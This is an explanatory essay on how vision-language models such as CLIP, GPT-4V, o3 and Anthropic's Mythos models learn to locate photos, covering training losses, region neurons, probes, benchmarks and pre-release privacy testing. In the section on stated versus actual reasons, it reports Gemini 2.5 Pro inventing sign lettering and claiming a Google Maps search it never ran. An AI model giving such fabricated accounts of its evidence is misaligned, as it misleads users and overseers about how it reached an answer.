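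Four beaches in a batch is a slightly generous assumption. Radford and colleagues kept at most 20,000 pairs for each search query, so a query for "beach" could supply at most one in 20,000 of the training pairs. That is about 1.6 per batch on average, although searches for seaside towns would add more. With batches of 256, the same query would supply about one photo in every 80 batches, and the model would mostly have to tell beaches from dogs and cars, which requires no knowledge of geography. CLIP also went through its data 32 times, so each beach photo was compared with many different sets of examples.

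If this explanation is right, CLIP should be bad at judging things that captions seldom mention, and it is. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP struggles to count objects and can be close to guessing when judging how far away the nearest car in a photo is. The distance to a car is at least as visible as the country where the photo was taken, but few people mention it in a caption.

### Predicting the place name

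A VLM that learns to produce the text itself has a different loss. For a caption with words w₁ to w_K it is

L = −Σₖ ln P(wₖ | image, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Take the same four captions, and assume that the model never meets another one that begins with "A beach in". It can then predict the first three words with certainty. At the fourth, a model that cannot tell the beaches apart gives each country a probability of ¼, so its loss is again ln 4. This time the whole loss falls on a single word, the name of the country.

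In real data, the preceding words make some countries more likely than others. Suppose that "A beach in" continues with "Portugal" 2% of the time. A model that ignores the photo has a loss of 3.91 nats on that word. If the model uses the cliffs and whitewashed houses in the photo to raise the probability to 40%, the loss falls by about 3 nats, to 0.92. The photo doesn't reduce the loss on "in" in this way, because the text alone predicts that word well enough.

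When a model is trained to predict captions, it chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, so how much recognising Portugal helps doesn't depend on which other photos are in the batch. But if a travel page has already mentioned Nazaré, the model can predict the name in the next caption by repeating it instead of using the photo, and will learn little about what Nazaré looks like.

OpenAI first trained a model to predict captions word by word, but gave this up because it was slow. The model learned to recognise common object categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occurred, in any order. Replacing that prediction with the contrastive loss made learning another four times as efficient. The choice seems to have affected how efficiently the model learned more than what it learned. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah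 and colleagues (2021) examined several CLIP models and an early version that OpenAI had trained to predict captions. They found its features "pretty similar" to those of the other models, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

### Region neurons in CLIP

A neuron in such a network outputs a high number when certain patterns appear in the input. Goh and colleagues studied the neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, where the features are most abstract. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly, generated images to activate it even more, and tested its response to pictures of written words.

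Some neurons respond to a region of the world in almost any form, including the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, clothing and wildlife, its politicians, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the region's place on a world map, even one without labels. The regions vary widely in size. A "Northern Hemisphere" neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forest, while another covers only the west coast of the United States.

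To count these neurons, the researchers showed the model pictures of English words and noted the five that activated each neuron most. In the mid-sized model they studied most closely, all five words were geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer. This count leaves out neurons that respond to words associated with a place, such as "hockey" for Canada. The researchers estimate that including them raises the share to about 4%, or roughly 100 neurons, and that a looser definition would raise it to 8%. Other neurons respond mainly to something else and weakly to a region, such as one for entrepreneurship that also responds to California.

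Learning from captions should produce features like these. Goh and colleagues point out that people draw on cultural knowledge when they caption photos, and that much of what they write online has a geographic context. For example, blizzards come up more often in connection with Canada, and Vegemite in connection with Australia. A single feature for everything Australian helps a model match images to captions about Australian things, whether or not the captions contain the word "Australia".

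CLIP recognised Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing, which activated the neurons for the corresponding regions. Its captions were in English, and Goh and colleagues found no case in which it responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script. The look of a Japanese sign can therefore be a visual clue to location, just as a style of roof can.

Faces are a clue too. The researchers labelled more than 400 images that activated one neuron associated with Africa to varying degrees, without seeing the strength of each activation. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest responses. Medium responses, which were far more common, came mostly from the ethnicity of people in the picture. The researchers suggest this is because almost any photo of a person gives some weak evidence of this sort, whereas flags are rare.

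Knowing what CLIP's neurons respond to does not explain how CLIP arrives at a location. The same researchers could easily trace how neurons combine to identify object categories, but cities were harder. In OpenAI's post on the work, *multimodal neurons*, they mention that CLIP often recognised their own photos of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. Yet they could not find a San Francisco neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was spread over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations or as some more complicated shape. Region neurons are therefore good evidence that captions teach geography, but they reveal little about where a model stores its finer details.

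### A map inside a text-only model

A VLM can learn what Portugal looks like from captioned images, but to answer with a latitude and longitude, it must also learn where Portugal is. Very few captions contain coordinates, and much of this location knowledge comes from ordinary text.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from text alone. They fed in the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as a weighted sum of the activations. With A as the matrix of activations, Y as the true coordinates and W as the weights, the probe minimises

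‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise individual places. The researchers tested the probe on names left out of the fitting. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average location.

| Llama 2 model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
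| 13 billion parameters | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the coordinates are present in a simple form.

An R² of 0.911 leaves a typical error of about 30% of the spread of the places, calculated as the square root of 1 − R² times the spread. For places within New York City, the error is 80% of their spread. The largest model encoded roughly where the world's cities are, but little about where a particular school or bridge is within one of them. Its largest improvement over the smaller models was on New York, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

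The paper also raises a serious objection to its own result, which is that the model may store only which country a place is in. The probe, which is trained on the true coordinates, could then learn a latitude and a longitude for each country and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out entirely, then had the probes locate places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, which would be 50% by chance. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised this error from 7% to 16%, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to get the missing country's direction right and its exact position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that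 the model represents space itself, and they concede that features for groups of countries could produce the same pattern.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons that track coordinates, found some, and ran simple interventions on them to check whether the model uses them. This makes their result more convincing, although it concerns place names in text, not photos. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used the data from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* and fitted curved surfaces instead of straight lines to the activations of the smallest Llama 2 model. It reports such a surface for 17,381 places in the mainland United States, which is somewhat reminiscent of the complicated shape that the OpenAI researchers had suspected in how their model represents San Francisco.

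A VLM can learn from captions what a named place or region looks like, and from other text where it is on the map. It could then combine the two to give coordinates for a photo, even if it had never seen a photo paired with coordinates.

### Recalling photos and recognising places

A correct answer may come from a photo that the model saw in training, from other photos of the same place, or from general clues such as vegetation. Radford and colleagues checked how much copies of test photos in the training data affected CLIP's accuracy. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 test sets and compared accuracy on each full set with accuracy on only its photos without near-copies. The median overlap was 2.2%. Country211 had the largest, 21.5%, because both it and part of CLIP's training data come from YFCC100M.

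Including the copies raised CLIP's accuracy on Country211 by only 0.2 percentage points. Since the copies make up 21.5% of the set, CLIP must have been about one percentage point more accurate on them than on the rest (0.2 divided by 0.215). A model that had memorised the country of every training photo would have got nearly all the copies right.

The researchers' explanation is that the text accompanying these photos often didn't mention the location, so remembering it would not have helped. The result rules out memorised photos as the source of CLIP's Country211 score, but it doesn't cover photos whose text names the place. CLIP may well remember a photo that appears on a thousand pages with "Lisbon" underneath. The detector may also have missed some copies, as the researchers acknowledge, and the copied photos may have been harder or easier than the others.

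The analysis also does not separate familiar places from new ones, because a new photo of a familiar bridge counts as clean. The difference matters because a model can recognise a bridge only if it has learned from earlier photos of that bridge. It can infer a region from its vegetation after learning from enough photos of the region, even if nobody had photographed the exact place before.

### How many examples a place needs

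Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in its training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted the images of each concept in five training datasets. They counted an image only if its caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP.

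Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

where n is the number of occurrences and a and b depend on the model and the test. If, say, b were 10 percentage points, a concept with 1,000 examples would score 10 points higher than one with 100, and the next 10 points would take 10,000.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether models recognize common concepts better only because more of the training photos for those concepts resemble the test photos. They examined models trained on a collection of 200 million image-caption pairs from which the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

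Country211 was one of the 17 classification tests in this analysis, but the main result averages over all of them, so it doesn't establish that countries follow the same trend. The counting method also suits objects better than countries. A tagging model can detect a goldfish in a photo, but it would have to geolocate the photo to tell whether it shows Ghana. The researchers report the same trend when they count only captions, which avoids this problem.

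Basu and colleagues found that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of the captions with a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. How often a country appears correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). If places do follow the rule, these gaps shrink because the scale is logarithmic. A country with a hundredth of another's captions would be two steps of b behind, which is a real handicap, but the model would still have some knowledge of it. This is consistent with CLIP having formed three neurons for parts of Africa, fewer than for many Western regions but more than a single one for the whole continent.

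The mix of places varies considerably with the language of the captions. South America's share is 26.4% in Spanish captions, and Japan is the most frequent country in Japanese captions. A developer who adds captions in more languages to serve more users will also add photos from more of the world, without intending to.

How often a country appears in the training data does not fully explain what a model learns about it. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54, on average) between how often a country appears in LAION and how varied its pictures are. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. More photos of fjords will do little to help a model recognise a Norwegian housing estate. Goh and colleagues found an Australia neuron in every CLIP model they examined but a UK neuron in only some.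 They guess that a model can merge Britain into Europe more easily than it can merge Australia into a larger region.

Larger models also seem to need fewer examples. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, and found that accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on a standard test of common objects. The gap was smaller for the more capable models. This would help explain why later models do better on obscure places, even if the web contains no more pictures of them.

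### Neighbouring districts

Captions name countries and cities far more often than they name the features that distinguish one district from another, so one would expect a model like CLIP to learn less about differences within a city. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, August 2026) supports this. It tested CLIP on 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown and Long Beach. The task was to identify which part each image came from.

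The researchers compared the original CLIP with versions they had trained on the task in different ways. They also cut each test image into 16-by-16-pixel blocks, shuffled them and counted how often the answer changed.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0% | 12.4% |
| New classifier, encoder unchanged | 38.5% | 10.8% |
| Last block of the encoder retrained | 75.9% | 45.6% |
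| Small added weights trained (LoRA) | 78.4% | 43.2% |
| Whole encoder retrained | 82.1% | 42.9% |

Training a new classifier on CLIP's existing features didn't help, but accuracy roughly doubled once training could change the encoder. Web captions had apparently not taught CLIP to bring out what distinguishes these districts, although Lee and colleagues caution that a better classifier might have extracted more from the unchanged features.

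CLIP had learned something about what the districts look like. Its accuracy without further training fell only slightly, to 36.2%, when descriptions of buildings, plants and streets replaced the district names. It fell to 11.2% when the descriptions were assigned to the wrong districts. This is what one would expect if CLIP had learned from captions to connect pictures with descriptive words as well as with names.

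The researchers then erased particular things from the images to see which ones mattered. For the version with added weights, erasing the vegetation changed 7.9% of the answers and erasing the sky changed 5.7%. Erasing vehicles changed less than 2%, and so did erasing written text. This shows that the model can do without signs most of the time. It doesn't prove that vegetation and sky are better clues than text, because they also take up more of a Street View image.

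The shuffling results suggest that retraining made CLIP more dependent on how a scene is arranged. But shuffling also ruined CLIP's recognition of ordinary objects, so this sensitivity is not specific to geolocation. Layout alone was not enough for the fully retrained model, whose accuracy fell by more than half, to 38.3%, when the researchers reduced the images to outlines.

The 82% result is weak evidence of how well the retrained models would do on new streets. More than half of the test images came from the same coordinates as a training image but faced another way, and 80% were within 50 metres of one. The models may have memorised several thousand street corners rather than learned what Hollywood looks like. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test on separate areas.

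### What captions leave unexplained

This account has the most trouble explaining scenes that people rarely caption with a place. In LAION, 85% of captions that mention a living room and 83% of those that mention a kitchen give no location. People also have little reason to write down where an empty road between two fields is. Yet the better models locate many street scenes that have no obvious clues.

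Part of the explanation is that even if captions rarely name a place, a large dataset still contains many that do. If 15% of a million living-room captions name a place, the model has 150,000 located living rooms to learn from. It can also apply what it learns from one kind of picture to another. A hotel's website names its town and shows its bedrooms, including windows and light switches of the kinds that nearby homes may also have. A holiday photo captioned "Tuscany" shows the roads and soil as well as the view. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies traces a particular correct guess back to the training photos behind it.

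Precision is also hard to explain this way, because a caption normally names a town or a landmark, and the probes found little information about positions within New York in the Llama 2 models. Yet Anthropic's Mythos models place almost a quarter of Flickr photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Many of these photos could show landmarks whose coordinates appear in text, and newer language models probably encode locations in much more detail than Llama 2. Reasoning from several weak clues while answering may also contribute. It is not known how much each of these adds, or whether Anthropic trained the models for geolocation.

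Conceptual Captions 3M, one of the training collections in the study by Udandarao and colleagues, would allow a fairly direct test of whether CLIP learns geography from place names in captions. Its makers replaced proper nouns with common ones, so a caption may mention a beach or a church but never Portugal. If place names do teach CLIP geography, a model trained on this collection should do much worse on Country211 than one trained on an equally large sample of captions with the names left in. Its features should also contain less information about countries, which one could check by training a classifier on them. If the classifier did nearly as well with either model's features, place names would matter less than this account assumes, and CLIP would be learning most of its geography from ordinary descriptions of what photos show.

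## Which parts of a model contribute to a location answer

Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion and one of the experts behind GeoRC, explained to Georgia Tech how he located a photo of a country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly answered Galicia.

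A VLM would need several of its parts to do the same. The vision encoder has to turn the few patches that contain the signposts into features that distinguish a flat post from a round one and preserve any lettering on the signs. The language model has to supply the country that uses flat posts and the coordinates of Galicia, because the photo shows neither. Reasoning in writing lets the model combine several clues before it answers. Tools can enlarge the signpost or find a web page about Spanish road signs.

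A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these parts depend on each other. Suppose the house and trees leave Galicia and northern Portugal equally likely, and flat, wide posts appear in 40% of Galician road scenes but only 5% of northern Portuguese ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the posts are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of these shares:

P(Galicia | posts) / P(Portugal | posts) = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.40 / 0.05) = 8

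The probability of Galicia is therefore 8/9, or 89%.

This assumes perfect vision. Suppose instead that the encoder registers flat posts in 80% of the scenes that have them and in 10% of those that don't. It then registers them in 38% of Galician scenes (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10) and 13.5% of Portuguese ones (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10). The odds of Galicia fall to 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. If the vision is perfect but the language model has not learned which country uses such posts, the odds stay at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

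A VLM may not calculate anything like this internally, but the example shows why one can't assign a fixed share of the skill to each part. Better vision helps here only if the model knows the fact about signposts, and knowing that fact helps little if the model can't make out the post. Researchers can instead change one thing at a time and measure how much worse the answers get.

### Text on signs

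Text is the easiest clue to isolate because researchers can erase it from a photo. For *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make four altered versions of each of 5,111 photos containing text. One version removed up to three pieces of text, and the other three replaced them with wording that suited the place, unrelated wording, or wording that pointed somewhere else. They asked 20 models for coordinates without written reasoning and scored each guess as 100 · e^(−0.005d), where d is the error in kilometres, so the score halves with every additional 139 km of error.

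The average score was 47.1 for the original photos and about 37.7, or roughly four-fifths as high, with the text removed. Every model did worse without the text. The lower score may overstate what the models can do without text, since the editor may not have removed all the writing from some photos.

False text reduced accuracy more than missing text did. It lowered the average score to 29.9 and raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of the place the false text indicated. Compared with the version without text, false text increased the error by an average of 1,577 km, and unrelated text increased it by 959 km even though it pointed to no particular place. Much of the harm from false text may therefore come from disrupting the model's guesses in general rather than steering them to a specific wrong place.

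The value of text also depends on the photo. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on photos with the visible text masked. City-level accuracy fell by 22–28% on street images from around the world, but by only about 6–7 percentage points on a set of photos from a single country. Many photos in that set were taken indoors or were full of brand names, and the name of a chain store does little to distinguish one city from another.

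A model has to interpret a sign as well as read it. Li and colleagues give the example of a street in Holland, Michigan, where the name on a sign may suggest the Netherlands while the surroundings suggest North America. To get this right, a model has to know that there is a Holland in Michigan or give the surroundings more weight than the name.

The "Stags Head" pub in Cape Town poses the same problem. Two of Anthropic's models confused it with the more famous one in New Zealand, though they evidently had no trouble reading the name. Opus 5 settled on Melbourne, where neither pub is, after what Anthropic describes as "confusion and consternation" in its reasoning.

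The famous pub has a higher prior probability. A model can overcome this if it knows about the other pub, or if it recognises enough of the street to rule out New Zealand. This example is consistent with Anthropic's view that its Mythos models gained from both better knowledge and better vision, but one photo isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Knowledge without a photo

Another of Anthropic's tests measures knowledge of places without images. The models had to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, using a search tool. Mythos Preview had a median error of 20 km, while always guessing New York City would have given 727 km. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km. Of these, 95 had mentioned things like student halls, venues or street names. Another 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, slang,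 local television and transit lines. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

This test also gives a rough indication of what separates stronger models from weaker ones. Sonnet 5's median error was about one and a half times Mythos Preview's on the posts, but ten times as large on the photos. If Mythos Preview simply knew more about places in general, the gap on the posts would probably be wider. The difference seems to lie more in vision, or in knowing what places look like. The comparison is far from clean, because searching may have helped Sonnet 5 more, and Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on the search tool limited every model's score.

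### Written reasoning and tools

*Mission: Impossible* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 outdoor images to test the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4o placed 15.8% of the images within 1 km when asked directly for coordinates and 18.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. LLaVA, an open-weight VLM, improved from 10.4% to 14.3%.

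The researchers then built a system called ETHAN, which placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 26.5% for the commercial tool GeoSpy. Its prompt has the model work through road markings and signs, soil and vegetation, vehicles, and cultural clues such as building styles before it answers. But ETHAN also uses a VLM that the researchers had fine-tuned on 30,000 images with known locations, so reasoning alone does not explain its lead over GPT-4o.

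Another experiment kept the fine-tuned model and changed only the prompt. On 2,000 of the images, the model placed 11.5% within 1 km with a direct request, 20.3% with a few examples, and 28.1% with the full ETHAN prompt. These results suggest that reasoning helps, but they may exaggerate how much. The fine-tuning used long explanations of clues, so the direct request may have suited the model badly. With that request, the model did worse than ordinary GPT-4o had done on the full test set.

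Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an average error of 499 km for ETHAN, but also that 91.4% of guesses were within 200 km, 95.6% within 750 km and 99.3% within 2,500 km. Even if every guess had missed by as much as these shares allow, the average would be about 336 km. The 28.7% may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

Longer reasoning and web search can make location answers less accurate. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs on 500 panoramas, each with a choice of four mostly neighbouring countries, after filtering out easy scenes such as those with national flags. GPT-5's accuracy fell by up to 2.5% when it reasoned at greater length, and GPT-4o's fell by 13.2% with web search. On a second set of 310 images, which contained more clues and required a more precise location, web access improved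 results by an average of 6.5%. One possible explanation is that reasoning and searching mainly help when a photo contains something specific to look up.

*GeoVista* (2025) describes how a model uses such tools. The model writes a thought and requests an action, and a program carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model answers or runs out of turns. To zoom, the model specifies a box in the image and receives an enlarged crop. The crop gives the encoder more pixels of the signpost, which could raise the 80% detection rate in the Galician example. A web search returns up to ten text sources and could supply the missing fact about Spanish posts.

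Another system, *LocationAgent* (2026), was clearly less accurate without either image search or text search. Image search contributed more. With text search alone, the system identified fewer cities than the same model did without any tools. Its prompt allowed only answers based on retrieved evidence, which in effect stopped the model from using what it already knew, and the model tended to run vague searches such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers".

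Jay and colleagues found an even larger loss when they gave GPT-4o results from Google Lens. The share of guesses in the correct country fell from 80% to under 4%. That figure is hard to believe because half of the guesses were still within 368 km, so a fault in the test may explain some of the decline. Anthropic's models had no tools when they located the Flickr photos, which shows that a model can do very well without them.

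### Stated reasons and actual reasons

GeoRC gives good reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning faithfully records how it reached its answer, so the reasoning may not show which clues mattered. The paper's three experts wrote 800 reasoning chains, or step-by-step explanations, for 500 Street View scenes. All three covered the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

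Talreja and colleagues asked each VLM to locate the scenes and explain its evidence in detail. A language model then scored how well each step of the VLM's explanation matched the expert's (precision, P) and how well each of the expert's steps matched the VLM's (recall, R), both out of 100. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines the two and is high only if both are high. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the city and country of each scene, but not the image, and had it invent an explanation.

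| Player or model | Correct country | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Radu Casapu | 97.3% | |
| Joshua Diao | 96.7% | |
| Tejas Santanam | 90.0% | |
| Average between experts | | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 64.4% | 22.4 |
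| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 64.0% | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Language model without the image | | 18.1 |

Georgia Tech summarises the accuracy results as 90% for the best model and 96% for the experts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly outscored one of the experts. Each expert's percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 150, so the experts' figures probably come from the shared scenes alone. With so few scenes, a gap of several points is uncertain.

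The experts agreed with each other only moderately, so there is no single correct explanation for a scene. The best models still scored about 13 points below them. GPT-4.1's explanations came closest to the experts', but it named the right country much less often than GPT-5 or the Gemini models, so explaining a location as an expert would is evidently a different skill from finding it.

The small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen3-VL, named the right country for about six scenes in ten, so they must have got useful information from the images. Yet their explanations were only slightly closer to the experts' than those a language model invented without an image. Their explanations seem to have left out information that helped them find the country. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the language model had the right country every time.

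Talreja and colleagues also describe errors in the models' explanations. In one Ukrainian scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have read the beginning of a town's name in faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and to have confirmed the location with a Google Maps search. It had no access to Google Maps, and the researchers mark the lettering as invented, but its answer, Ukraine, was correct. In a Czech scene, it mistook a roadside post for a specifically German design and answered Germany. Other explanations cited features found almost anywhere, such as a blue sky with white clouds. The models also overlooked small details that the experts used, including snow poles in Norway and the striped ends of a bridge in Panama.

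James Hays, one of the researchers, thinks that the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support their answer. He points out that invented clues often fit the correct location. If a model had based its answer on a clue that wasn't in the photo, its answer should usually be wrong. The match is easier to explain if the model had already reached its answer and then produced a clue to fit it.

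Consistent with this, *GeoAgent* (Roy, 2026) found that models able to explore Street View had only a limited ability to correct themselves after starting from a wrong hypothesis. Training can also encourage models to reason backwards from an answer. To produce ETHAN's training explanations, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each image with its true address and coordinates, and asked how the clues led there.

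GeoRC's results could also mean that a blurred sign gives the encoder a weak but real signal, such as a general impression of Cyrillic, which the language model turns into specific letters. The model would have invented the word, but the impression would still have contributed to the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) separates steps that describe an image from steps that draw inferences, and calls a descriptive step faithful if it matches the image. By that standard, the claim about the bus stop is unfaithful even if the lettering helped the model identify Ukraine. A model can also describe a road sign accurately without using it to choose a location.

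Another possibility is that the explanations do not record the models' reasoning. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the explanation that users see may be a separate text written afterwards. *GeoCloak* (2026), which proposes editing photos to hide location clues, accordingly calls such texts "generated explanations" and does not assume access to a model's hidden reasoning. In that case, GeoRC's results would show that models are poor at reporting how they found a place, but not whether they reasoned their way to it.

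A low score may also mean only that a model used different clues from the experts. Jay and colleagues found that GPT-4o and inexperienced human players did well and badly with similar kinds of clues, but their errors on individual images were only weakly correlated (0.196). This suggests that the model and the players often relied on different information. The experts' explanations have limits too. The experts occasionally used the game's compass, which the models didn't have, and a good player may recognise a place before being able to say why. Talreja and colleagues suggest studying the experts' tacit knowledge.

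*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes GeoSkill, a system that retrieves written geographic rules for the model to apply. GeoSkill reached a recall of 63 on GeoRC, close to the experts' average of 65. This score does not show that the rules determined the model's answers, because rules written in the terms that experts use would make its explanations sound more like an expert's either way.

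A more direct test is to change a clue that the model names and see whether its answer changes. Liu and colleagues tried this on 2,500 images that ETHAN had placed within 1 km of the true location. They slightly altered features mentioned in its reasoning, such as vegetation or road markings, and report that accuracy fell by 74.3%. They also report that it fell below 10%, but the two figures conflict, because ETHAN had placed all of these images correctly beforehand and a 74.3% fall would leave accuracy at about 26%. A large drop would suggest that the named clues matter, but changes designed to fool a model can disrupt how it processes the whole scene. To separate these effects, the test would need a comparison with equally strong changes to features the model did not mention.

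The most plausible account is that models both recognise places and reason from clues. *SIGNPOST-Bench*, which asks for coordinates alone, suggests that they recognise many places, or at least countries, without working through the clues. When recognition leaves several candidates, as with the pub in Cape Town, models can decide between them by reasoning and searching further. How often each happens is unknown.

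None of these experiments found a part of a VLM that only locates photos. They mostly changed the models' images, prompts and tools, so they can't rule out that some internal features specialise in places, as some of CLIP's neurons do. But locating photos relies on several abilities that have other uses. The ability to read a street sign also lets a model read a menu, the ability to pick out a distant signpost helps it describe a road, and knowledge of foreign road signs helps it advise people planning to drive abroad. This makes the skill hard to remove from a trained model without damaging something else.

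## Why testing before release underrated it

OpenAI tested its early VLM, GPT-4V, for photo geolocation before making it widely available in September 2023, so a lack of testing does not explain why the ability was underrated. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists geolocation under privacy and warns that people could use it to locate someone who does not want to be found.

### What OpenAI tested in 2023

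OpenAI used public datasets to measure "broad geolocation", such as whether the model could name the city in a photo. It concluded that in most cases the model could not narrow a location beyond the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone". It gave no accuracy figure to support this conclusion and did not say what score would have been too high. A high score would also have been partly welcome, because OpenAI regarded geolocation as a sign of world knowledge and a help to users searching for a place.

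The format of the test is unclear. OpenAI defines its accuracy tests as questions with five options to choose from. It describes its tests on CAPTCHAs and on identifying people as accuracy tests, but lists the geolocation tests without saying what type they were. If they had five options, a model that knew the city for a share k of the photos and guessed at random on the rest would score

score = k + (1 − k)/5

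A score of 80% would then mean that the model knew the city for 75% of the photos. But if the wrong options were all on other continents, the model could get full marks by recognising only the continent. Such a test can overstate how well a model knows cities, and it can't show whether a model can also identify the street.

Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured distances instead in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*. They gave GPT-4V the IM2GPS photos and prompted it to work from broad levels, such as country and city, down to the exact location. GPT-4V placed 24% of the photos within 1 km. Its median error was 13 km, the lowest of the systems they compared, which included the purpose-built PIGEOTTO. Because the test set is small, the true share within 1 km could plausibly be from about 19% to 30%.

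These results contradict OpenAI's conclusion less than they seem to, because that conclusion was about most cases and it fits most of these photos. The median error of 13 km is about what one would expect from a model that usually identifies the city, and three-quarters of the guesses missed by more than a kilometre.

People could still be at risk even if the model fails on most photos. Suppose someone has posted ten photos from around their home, and the model has a 24% chance of placing each one within 1 km. If the guesses succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or 94%. Real guesses wouldn't be fully independent, and a stalker would still have to work out which one was right, but several guesses in the same neighbourhood would help with that.

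IM2GPS may also understate the risk. Mendes and colleagues note that many of its photos, such as one of an empty field, contain too few clues for anyone to place them precisely, and that only 19% contain text. But Georgia Tech slides on this experiment raise the concern that GPT had memorised the test photos, which would inflate the result.

Alan Ritter, who co-wrote the paper, criticises OpenAI more sharply. He told Georgia Tech in July 2026 that the company had said geolocation wasn't a concern and had claimed that the model could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. The criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI did describe geolocation as a privacy concern. Ritter's claim that the models were among the best available at the task is better supported, and OpenAI's account gave no indication that GPT-4V rivalled the best purpose-built systems.

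James Hays, another co-author, shows the card in his Georgia Tech lecture slides, *Geolocation*, shortly before three of ChatGPT's guesses. Two missed by about 200 km and one by 700 metres. A statement about typical accuracy leaves out the close guess, which is the one that matters to someone in hiding.

### The discovery of o3's skill

OpenAI's o3 made the ability famous. In April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that o3 could sometimes work out exactly where someone had taken a nondescript beach photo. A year later, Goedecke wrote in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that o3 had been out for two weeks before Piper posted about it, without anyone noticing how good it was at this.

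The dates don't support that claim. OpenAI published o3's system card on 16 April 2025. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4 mini* (2025), a summary of a talk show dated 17 April, already mentions o3 locating private homes precisely. That is one line in a weak source, but the claim fails even without it. Willison's *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025) described the skill in detail on 26 April. If Piper posted by that date, she did so at most ten days after the system card came out, and if she posted later, Willison had noticed the skill before her.

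Researchers had also published the main finding before o3 came out. Mendes and colleagues reported GPT-4V's accuracy in 2024, and Jay and colleagues tested 16 VLMs in February 2025. The news in April was how easily anyone could use this ability. Willison needed only a $20-a-month subscription and a one-line request to guess the location of a photo without obvious landmarks.

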